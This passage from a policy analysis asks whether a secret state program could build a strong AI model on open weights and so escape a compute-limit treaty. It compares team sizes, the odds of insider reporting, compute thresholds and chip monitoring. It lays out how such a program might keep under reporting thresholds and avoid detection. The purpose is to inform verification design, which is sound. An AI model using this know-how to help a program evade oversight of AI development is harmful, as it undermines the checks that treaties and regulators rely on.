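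When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, it said it was "bottlenecked by compute". It did not say that it had reached the limit of K2.5. Composer 2.5, also built on K2.5, improved further. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in software engineering for a fraction of the price.

In June 2026 Cursor gave details of its first model trained from scratch. 机器之心 reported that it has more than 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, it uses 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor's earlier models, and Cursor meant it to work beyond coding.

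SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 about three weeks later. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, and it is almost certainly the one Cursor had announced. An internal memo compared it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor calls it "our most intelligent model" in *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

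It would be easy to read this as proof that Cursor had outgrown open weights. But Cursor changed almost everything else at the same time:

- **Data.** The training text included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers and AI agents work on code. Cursor also broadened the mix with research papers and tasks from science and engineering.
- **RL tasks.** Cursor used groups of AI agents to build new training environments, some of which it says would have taken hundreds of engineers months. It designed many of the problems so that even the leading models would fail at them.
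- **Size and compute.** The new model has about 45% more parameters in total than K2.5, and Cursor had far more chips to train it on.

Cursor has not published results from giving K2.5, or a larger open model, the same data, tasks and compute. That comparison would have shown how much the new base contributed. Cursor also could not use its own benchmark, CursorBench, to compare Grok 4.5 with its rivals, because it had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase in the training data. It therefore left the benchmark out of the announcement.

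Cursor still sells the smaller Composer 2.5 and says it will release more models of that size. Grok 4.5 costs four times as much as Composer 2.5 per input token and 2.4 times as much per output token. Some of the improvement in Grok 4.5 thus comes with a higher running cost, and a secret program would need more chips to run the larger model.

### One field and many

Composer 2 came close to the best closed models of its time at the work Cursor trained it for. The scores below are percentages, with the developer's own figure in brackets where Cursor also lists one. The other scores come from Cursor's tests, except Claude Opus 4.6's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench, which Cursor took from the benchmark's official leaderboard. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real bugs in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks a model carries out by typing commands.

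| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 improved most on the tasks closest to its training. It gained 25 points over K2.5 on CursorBench, 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, and 1 to 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on which reported score for K2.5 is right. CursorBench comes from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers, and its tasks are unlike those in the public tests. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two of the SWE-bench tests, and the instructions are much shorter.

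This specialisation would suit a program that wants a model for one purpose. Cursor beat Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own benchmark, starting from a base that was 22 points behind. Moonshot raised its hacking score from 33% to 81% by training an existing model further. Neither developer needed to pretrain a new base to make a large gain in one field.

The evidence is weaker for a program that wants broad ability. Cursor's published comparisons for Composer 2 cover only software work, so they don't measure how its training affected the model's other skills. On Amazon's private business tasks, even Kimi K3.1 Pro scored less than a fifth as high as Claude Fable 5.2. A program would have to close a gap like that in every field it cared about, with separate data and RL tasks for each.

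The later Grok models show broader gains, but the team also kept changing the base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's, and a longer RL run on harder tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares the two versions on seven benchmarks, and Grok 4.7 scores higher on all of them. Scores rose from 40.4% to 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, from 53.0% to 64.0% in electrical engineering, from 48.5% to 56.7% in clinical reasoning, from 15.8% to 19.6% in legal work, and from 20.3% to about 38% on long terminal tasks.

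SpaceXAI and Cursor enlarged the base and lengthened the RL run at the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures which change produced the wider improvement. Even with a much larger base and more RL, Grok 4.7's performance was uneven. It still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 20 points on the terminal tasks but scored almost three times as high on legal work.

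## How many people each route needs

A program that has to prepare data and RL tasks for every field it covers needs people as well as chips. A larger staff also makes it more likely that outsiders will hear of the program, because anyone who knows about it could report it. Published headcounts for language models run from ten people to more than a thousand, but developers count different things.

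### Teams that pretrained a model

VentureBeat describes Arcee AI as a company of only 30 people, but Sirovatka and colleagues credit 66 people by name for Trinity Large: 29 from Arcee AI, 7 from Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters, and 30 from DatologyAI, which prepared all the pretraining text. Counting only people at the company that released the model would miss more than half of them.

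The run probably did not need all 66 people credited. Arcee AI credited almost its whole staff, including its chief executive, and the people credited from DatologyAI include three company leaders. The credits also don't show how much time each person spent on the model.

Large developers credit many more people. To estimate the size of the field, Scher and colleagues collected published contributor counts: 168 for Kimi K2, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 470 for GPT-5, 559 for Llama 3 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Such lists overstate how many people a model needs, because developers use them to give credit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists roughly 260 contributors, of whom about 210 are in research and engineering, 27 labelled data, and 24 work in business and compliance. DeepSeek also credits people who have since left the company, and probably many who spent most of the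 year on other projects.

The lowest figure for pretraining comes from OpenAI. In a recorded conversation the company published in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked three of the people behind GPT-4.5 how small a team could retrain GPT-4. One of them, Alex Paino, estimated five to ten people. He said OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of about that standard, with far fewer people by reusing work from the GPT-4.5 project.

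Paino estimated how many people it would take to repeat a known run with OpenAI's code, data, clusters and experience, not counting the people who had built those things. A state that has never pretrained a large model could not do it with ten people, but one whose companies have pretrained many might come close if it could use their staff and software.

### Teams that built on existing weights

The smallest teams are academic. Ten people wrote the paper on s1, the Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. *INTELLECT-3* has 22 authors, who also built the RL software they used. Some of their tasks came from the Environments Hub, a community platform run by Prime Intellect, so people outside the 22 probably built some of the tasks.

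The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 18 core contributors, followed by a much longer alphabetical list of other contributors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also names all 18 as authors, so they already knew the base model and worked alongside the people who had made it. A program that downloads a model has neither advantage and would probably need more people to do the same work.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* names 54 people as the Composer research team, including the company's chief executive and Niklas Muennighoff, who was first author on s1. The list does not include the staff of Fireworks, which generated the attempts for RL.

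| Model | Starting point | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen model | 10 | Authors |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's own V3 | 18 | Core contributors only |
| INTELLECT-3 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | 22 | Authors |
| Composer 2 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 54 | Cursor's research team |
| GPT-4, retrained | Random weights | 5–10 | Paino's estimate, using OpenAI's existing code, data and clusters |
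| Trinity Large | Random weights | 66 | Nearly all of Arcee AI, plus staff of two partners |
| Kimi K2 | Random weights | 168 | Authors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Random weights | 199 | Authors, including data labellers and business staff |

Cursor's team was almost twice the size of Arcee AI's entire staff, even though Cursor started from a finished model. The amount of training a project adds seems to affect its headcount at least as much as the choice of route.

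### The work, function by function

| Work | From scratch | Built on existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Trillions of tokens to collect, filter and rewrite | Removed, unless the program does continued pretraining |
| Architecture and scaling tests | Needed | Removed, but the program has to choose a base |
| Running the cluster | Needed | Kept |
| RL tasks and environments | Needed for a strong agent | Kept |
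| Evaluation | Needed | Kept |
| Acquiring weights | None | Added: a download for open weights, an insider or intrusion for stolen ones |

Building on existing weights saves the most people in data preparation. DatologyAI supplied 45% of the people credited on Trinity Large. Its staff generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, using software that ran on several kinds of chips. A program that only fine-tunes a model or applies RL skips this work. Cursor still had to do some of it, because its continued pretraining needed a large data mix that was mostly code, but it could rely on Moonshot for general text.

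Arcee AI also spent staff time on design questions that teams building on existing weights don't face. Its engineers trained a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, trimmed it to make smaller ones, and compared the sizes in small runs. They tried a way of splitting text that needed about 29% fewer tokens for English, but dropped it because they could not show that it improved the model. They also developed a new method for spreading tokens evenly among the model's experts.

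Choosing a base takes much less work than designing one, though it still calls for judgement. Cursor compared GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on three private tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best at tracking changes to files and at predicting Cursor's own code. But Cursor chose K2.5, which did best on programming knowledge and ran efficiently on its systems. Cursor left out tests of agent skills because it had found that RL can change those skills drastically.

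Both routes need engineers who can keep a large cluster running. All seven Prime Intellect staff credited on Trinity Large also co-wrote *INTELLECT-3*, so they have worked on both routes within a few months. For Trinity Large, the engineers tried successive test versions of PyTorch, the standard training software, until they found one that ran properly on the new B300 chips. They also set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes.

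Cursor needed equally specialised people. Its engineers wrote their own low-level chip code for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. When they used a faster, approximate form of division to convert numbers to 4 bits, training broke down after about a hundred RL steps. A program doing a light fine-tune could use standard software and avoid most of this work.

Large-scale RL requires systems that a small fine-tuning project doesn't need. Cursor ran training, environments, inference and evaluation as four separate services, with AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Each attempt at a task ran in its own virtual machine, and a single cluster could start more than 500 of these a second. Cursor also ran a copy of its product's servers so that the model could practise with the same tools Cursor's customers use.

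People also have to watch what RL teaches the model. During training, Composer 2 started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes did everything through the command line. Cursor's researchers added rewards to correct such habits as they appeared. Cursor already had much of the infrastructure for this work because it sells a coding tool, whereas a secret program might have to build its own.

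Evaluation can take as many people as infrastructure. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 people in research and data, 19 in evaluation and 17 in infrastructure for a research agent built by StepFun, a Chinese AI company. Research reports are hard to score automatically, which may explain the large evaluation group. A program building a model for software attacks could check most of the model's output by running it, and would need fewer evaluators.

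Comparing Composer 2's 54 people with Trinity Large's 66 understates how many people a program saves by building on existing weights. The Trinity Large preview had only a short stage of RL, so a from-scratch program with Cursor's ambitions would need people for both pretraining and extensive RL. Adding the two lists gives 120, or perhaps 100 after allowing for engineers who could do both jobs. Cursor's route would then save nearly half the staff. A light fine-tune like s1, with ten people against 66, saves about 85%. These figures are rough because they come from credit lists, but the share of staff saved by reusing weights clearly shrinks as a program does more RL.

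### How far AI agents reduce the numbers

Most of these headcounts date from before AI agents could do long stretches of engineering on their own. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

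That does not mean one engineer can replace 45, because some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done by hand, and people still have to direct and review it. A more useful Anthropic estimate, from September 2026, is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. If it is right, people still led about three-quarters of the work at a company with some of the best agents available.

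METR, working outside the laboratories, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That task length had been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

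A program can check the answers to METR's longest tasks and much of the work in the table above. An agent can write a data filter, speed up chip code or build an RL environment, as Cursor's agents did for Grok 4.5, and then test the result.

Agents help less when each test needs the whole cluster. When Trinity Large's early runs failed, agents might have suggested the fixes sooner, but each trial run would still have taken about two days. People also have to replace faulty chips and decide whether to stop an expensive run.

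A secret program would probably have weaker agents than Anthropic. Using a closed model would send its code to the company that hosts the model, so an analyst should assume it runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Open models are four to ten months behind closed ones. At METR's rate of doubling, that lag reduces a 27-hour time horizon to between 4 and 12 hours. Such agents are still useful, but they take up chips that the program could use for training.

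No developer has published team sizes for the same project done with and without agents, so any estimate of how much agents reduce headcount is a judgement. Anthropic's 26% figure suggests a modest cut, while its figures for code suggest a much larger one. Halving the headcounts in the table is a reasonable assumption for late 2026. That would mean about ten people for a project like INTELLECT-3, 25 to 30 for one like Composer 2, and around 50 for a from-scratch program that also does large-scale RL. If headcount falls by the same proportion on both routes, the gap between them also shrinks, from dozens of people to perhaps twenty.

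Barnett warns that if AI systems could automate AI research, restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective. Detection would also be harder, because a smaller program has fewer people who might reveal it.

### The chance that someone reports

Suppose that each person who knows about a secret program has the same chance, p, of reporting it in a given year. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the n people decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

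chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance per person | 10 people | 30 people | 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | more than 99.9% |

If p is 1%, a team of ten has a one-in-ten chance of exposure each year, and a team of 150 has a more than three-in-four chance. Cutting the team from 150 people to 30 therefore removes most of the risk. Nobody has measured p for programs of this kind, and the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

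The risk of a report also continues after training ends. INTELLECT-3 took two months, but its 22 authors would still know about it afterwards. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a program each year, the chance of at least one report over five years is 67% with 22 people and 96% with 66. Building on existing weights therefore protects a program more by needing a smaller team than by shortening the training.

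The formula assumes that people decide independently, but members of one team live under the same conditions. They may share the same loyalty to the program and the same fear of punishment, or all learn at once that it is breaking a treaty. Suppose that in half of all programs nobody would ever report, and in the other half p is 2%. The average is still 1%, but the results change:

- For 10 people, the chance of a report falls only from 10% to 9%.
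- For 30 people, it falls from 26% to 23%.
- For 150 people, it falls from 78% to 48%, and no increase in size could take it above 50%.

Large teams are therefore less likely to give themselves away than the simple formula suggests. The formula overestimates this risk most in the states that matter most to an inspector, where everyone on the team faces severe punishment for talking.

Assuming that everyone is equally likely to make a report causes a different kind of error. Variation alone matters little. If one person has a 10% chance of reporting and nine have none, the chance of a report is 10%, almost the same as with ten people at 1% each. But a program can vet ten people more carefully than 150, so p is probably lower in small teams. In a large program, many people may also know too little to report anything. A data labeller or an electrician might never learn what the model is for,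 so n should count only those who understand what they have seen.

The two routes probably differ in p as well. Someone who helps pretrain a large model after a treaty bans such runs can hardly mistake the work for something ordinary. But someone who fine-tunes an open model is doing what thousands of lawful companies do, and might need to know the total compute before suspecting a violation. Scher and colleagues expect some people in secret projects to report out of fear of superintelligence. That motive is probably weaker when the starting model has been public for a year.

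Rules can raise p. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, void any non-disclosure agreement that stood in the way, and offer asylum. It does not include payment, which Scher and colleagues think other states might see as bribing citizens to betray their country. But asylum helps only people who can leave, and a state could stop its program's staff from travelling.

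### Researchers who would be missed

Even if nobody talks, outsiders might notice that certain people have disappeared from public work. Barnett argues that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program unnoticed.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The published lists they collected total 2,708 people, and they nearly doubled that to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail. They think the group critical to frontier work is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". The MIRI draft would have states interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields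 and track their employment.

Published author lists already allow some of this tracking. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks contributors who have left the company with an asterisk, including at least two of R1's 18 core contributors. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used the same mark for Fuli Luo, whose name later appeared in the author list for a 2026 model from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. An analyst could look for people who leave and do not reappear. A missing name would be weak evidence on its own, because people also retire, start companies or join firms that publish nothing.

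The argument is strongest for a program trying to advance the frontier. A program that accepts a model some months behind can recruit much more widely. Arcee AI had never pretrained anything like Trinity Large before it started, and Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Even more people can fine-tune open models and run RL on them, so ten or twenty could leave ordinary jobs for a program that builds on such models without being noticed.

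A state could also run the program inside an existing AI company, so that no researchers would disappear from their usual jobs. To counter this, the MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies. The auditors would be more likely to notice a hundred people working on a new base model than a dozen retraining an old one.

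## Which route compute thresholds would register

No treaty in force limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. The MIRI draft is the most complete proposal for such a limit, and negotiators would probably also borrow from domestic rules that already use compute thresholds, especially those of the EU and California. Monitoring could miss a run that breaks one of these rules, because a program might use chips that inspectors have not found.

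### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set three limits:

- States must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and obtain approval for it.
- No post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- No training run of any kind may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

To get approval, a developer hands over its training code, training data and estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

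The draft defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, RL, self-play, and large searches for good settings if they update the weights. Including these searches could matter a great deal to a program that builds on existing weights. Fine-tuning Trinity Large once on Arcee AI's full set of examples takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which needs approval. Ten trials with different settings take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft forbids if the trials are one search. Scher and colleagues don't specify when a series of trials becomes a search, or whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total.

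The limit on post-training is lower because of the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but they think states could prevent major changes to them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. A company halfway through a pretraining run when the treaty took effect would presumably have only 10²³ FLOP to finish it.

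The draft favours a lawful developer that builds on existing weights, even though it sets a lower limit for that route. A developer that starts from random weights may use 10²⁴ FLOP. One that starts from Llama 3.1 405B may add only 10²³ FLOP, but the finished model will have been trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, 38 times the limit for training from scratch.

A limit of 10²³ FLOP is probably too high to prevent large changes. DeepSeek used about that much on the RL and fine-tuning that turned V3 into R1, one of the best-known improvements in a model's reasoning. MIRI accepts some progress of this kind because its main aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than every advance on today's models. It calls its numbers a best guess and describes the 10²⁴ limit as a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence below it with the methods and data available before the agreement.

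A fixed limit also allows very different amounts of training on different models. By the size-based formula, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 160 billion tokens, Qwen3.8 27B on 620 billion, or Trinity Large on 1.3 trillion. The reporting threshold has the same effect. Arcee AI's light tuning of Trinity Large on 20 billion tokens took 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and nobody would have had to report it. The same tuning on Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and need the approval of two governments. Companies that routinely adapt the largest open models would have to declare much of their ordinary work, and inspectors would have to review many more runs than the few large pretraining runs.

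For a secret program, the reporting threshold matters more than the two bans. Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is only 30% above the limit for new models, and outsiders' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three or more, so an analyst could seldom prove that such a run had broken the ban. But it used 130 times the compute that requires a report, so any reasonable estimate would show that an undeclared run of that size was a breach. The consequences would be serious on either route, because the parties must assume that any unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence, even if the program's goal was only a better coding model.

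### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, but the Act does not cap training compute.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closest to addressing the choice of route. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the modified model's provider, the party legally responsible for it, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) when the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise. The lower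 threshold is based on 10²³ because the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose once its training exceeds that amount.

The fixed thresholds, which apply when the original model's training compute can't be estimated, are usually stricter than one-third of the actual figure. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a modifier may add up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ before becoming the provider, and RL on the scale of R1 is far below that. If nobody could estimate V3's compute, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²², and the same RL would be three times that. Whether a modifier becomes the provider therefore depends partly on how much the original developer has published.

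The European Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would penalise anyone who works on large models. That is a sensible reason when deciding which company should write the documentation. In a treaty, however, a relative threshold would give the most freedom to whoever starts from the model with the most compute already spent, whereas the MIRI draft gives everyone the same allowance. For example, suppose two programs each add 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Cursor added for Composer 2. The program that starts from Kimi K2.5, which took 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would use about five times its one-third threshold, while the program that starts from Llama 3.1 405B would stay under its threshold of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

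The European Commission set the threshold at a third of the base model's training compute to spare most fine-tuning, and in 2025 it expected few modifications to reach it. Cursor passed it within a year. The company says it added about three times the compute of its base, which is nine times the threshold. If the original model poses no systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties, since it has to document only its own changes and data. But the modified model can itself become a systemic-risk model, because the guidelines count the compute used to train the reused weights toward the total. Cursor's Composer 2 took about 10²⁵ FLOP on top of K2.5's 5.9 × 10²⁴, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

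The EU AI Act's compute thresholds apply only once someone places a model on the EU market. Internal use counts as placement only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A state program that never sold access to its model would fall outside the rules however much compute it used. Treaty negotiators could borrow the EU's method of counting compute, but the Act would not help them find a hidden training run.

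### California's law and the American bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, but they don't need permission to train.

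Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Moonshot's open-weight model K2.5, took at most about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even counting all of Moonshot's compute. That is less than half of SB 53's threshold. The model that Cursor trained from scratch with SpaceXAI probably took 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If those estimates are right, SB 53 covers the model Cursor trained from scratch but none of its work on open weights.

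The California Legislature partly recognized this gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, the stricter California bill. That bill also used 10²⁶, combined with a training cost above $100 million. Its separate threshold for modified models was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning, costing more than $10 million, on a model the bill already covered.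 Cursor might have reached that compute threshold with Composer 2.5, but the base model, K2.5, was far too small to be covered, so the bill would not have applied.

Most federal proposals also set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than that, including fine-tuning, RL and other substantial changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this would cover even a light fine-tune of a model that had already passed 10²⁶, whereas the EU's one-third rule would exempt such a fine-tune. The main duties apply only to companies that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Arcee AI, which has raised less than $50 million, would be exempt from those duties however much compute it used.

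The regulator created by the FRONTIER Act could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That protects small companies as computing gets cheaper, but the compute needed for a given ability is falling severalfold a year, so a dangerous model becomes more likely to stay under the threshold. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately raise or lower the limits, but the change lasts only thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to it.

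Two other federal texts, the draft Great American AI Act and a bill introduced in September 2025, use 10²⁶. The draft act mostly follows the state laws' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the September bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

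Other proposals depend less on compute. An executive order of June 2026 defines the models it covers through classified benchmarks, according to ML Strategies. A test of ability would register a strong model whether its developer pretrained it from scratch or built on existing weights, but only after someone had trained it and let the government test it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs to their development. Those inputs could include training compute, which would bring the bill closer to a compute cap than anything in American law. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

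Under some of these rules, a model theft could come to light through the developer whose model was stolen, even if the thief's later training used too little compute to reach any threshold. The FRONTIER Act lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident, and developers must plan how to identify and respond to such incidents. The Act's definition of a frontier model excludes models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, many of which are good starting points for further training.

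### Whether generated attempts and synthetic text count

The same program can fall above or below a compute threshold depending on which compute its developer has to count. Most of the difficulty comes from the compute used to generate the model's attempts during RL and to produce synthetic training text with another model.

| Rule | Attempts generated during RL | Synthetic training text |
|---|---|---|
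| MIRI draft | Not specified, but probably part of the run | Not specified, and probably outside the run if someone generates it beforehand |
| EU, for the 10²⁵ line | Not named, but the general rule implies that they count | Counts, including discarded text, unless it is public |
| EU, for models without systemic risk | Count only if they contribute directly to updating the weights | Probably doesn't count |
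| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | RL counts, but neither definition names the attempts | Not listed |

The entries for the MIRI draft are based on an interpretation of its wording. Scher and colleagues define a run as a process that optimises parameters. In RL, the model generates its attempts during that process, whereas a program can finish generating synthetic text months before training begins.

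The European Commission's guidelines give the most detail on which compute counts. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private text and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning should apply to failed RL attempts, although the guidelines don't mention them. Developers may leave out compute spent on failed experiments, training the teacher model in distillation, and training the separate models that score RL attempts.

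The EU's method also lets developers leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, on the ground that nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. This exemption helps programs that build on open models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on public datasets of reasoning generated by DeepSeek's model, and it would count none of the compute that produced them. Arcee AI used private synthetic text for Trinity Large, so it would have to count the compute that generated it. That was perhaps 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would raise the model's total from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

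An addition of that size rarely matters for a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but it can change the legal status of a run near the MIRI limits. Under those limits, a pretraining run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP is legal with approval, but using another 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate private synthetic text makes it illegal if that compute counts toward the total.

R1 is an even closer case. The estimate of 10²³ FLOP comes from chip-hours, so it already includes generating the attempts. If the model trained on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, and leaving it out lowers the total to about 8 × 10²². DeepSeek also ran the RL in two stages. On the same assumptions, R1-Zero took about 7 × 10²² FLOP and R1 about 3 × 10²², so each is under the limit unless the stages are counted together. The assumed utilisation matters as much as these counting choices. At 35% instead of 20%, the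 estimate for R1-Zero alone would be 1.3 × 10²³. The inspectors, the developer and a foreign intelligence agency could therefore honestly disagree about whether R1 crossed the limit.

### Four programs compared with the rules

The table applies the rules to four programs whose compute is known or can be estimated from public figures. The last column covers SB 53 and the American bills that use a 10²⁶ threshold.

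| Program | Compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | EU AI Act | 10²⁶ rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on the scale of Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Over the limit for new models | General-purpose model, but no presumption of systemic risk | Below |
| Light fine-tuning of Trinity Large | 1.6 × 10²¹ | No report needed | 0.1% of the original, so no new provider | Below |
| RL on the scale of R1, added to DeepSeek-V3 | about 10²³ | Needs approval, and may be over the post-training limit | 3% of the original, so no new provider | Below |
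| Further training on the scale of Composer 2, added to Kimi K2.5 | about 10²⁵ | 100 times the post-training limit | New provider, with a presumption of systemic risk | Below |

All four programs fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, whether or not the compute behind the starting weights is counted. Rules with that threshold were meant to cover only the most advanced developers, and a treaty that used it would cover none of the four. The EU's rules treat only the largest addition as serious.

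The MIRI draft is the only one that would register three of the four cases, and its result depends more on the amount of training than on the route. Composer 2, which was built on open weights, exceeds the draft's limit by more than Trinity Large, which was pretrained from scratch. Light fine-tuning falls below every threshold, but the model in that case has few active parameters. The same tuning on Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to be reported.

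The entry for Trinity Large is likely to change soonest. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold to tenfold a year, a program could match Trinity Large today with roughly 2 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the threshold for the ban on new models, so the program would violate the treaty only by failing to report. The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient training, partly to slow this decline, but the restrictions can't undo progress made before a treaty takes effect.

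### What monitoring would notice

The draft's system for finding training runs starts with chips. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. States would have 120 days to list their clusters and would then have to update the list at least every 90 days. Chips form a cluster if they are in one place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. A program that hid 500 chips would be in breach before it trained anything. Smaller groups of chips could stay outside the system as long as nobody used them for forbidden training.

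Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit their limits on FLOP. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, which for an H100 is about 990 trillion operations a second, the same as its full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen chips then reach the reporting line in:

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI calls that unprecedentedly long and thinks that someone might detect it.

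The table applies the same arithmetic to the post-training limit and to larger clusters. The second column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard it is to find a data centre of about each cluster's size.

| H100s | Finding them | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
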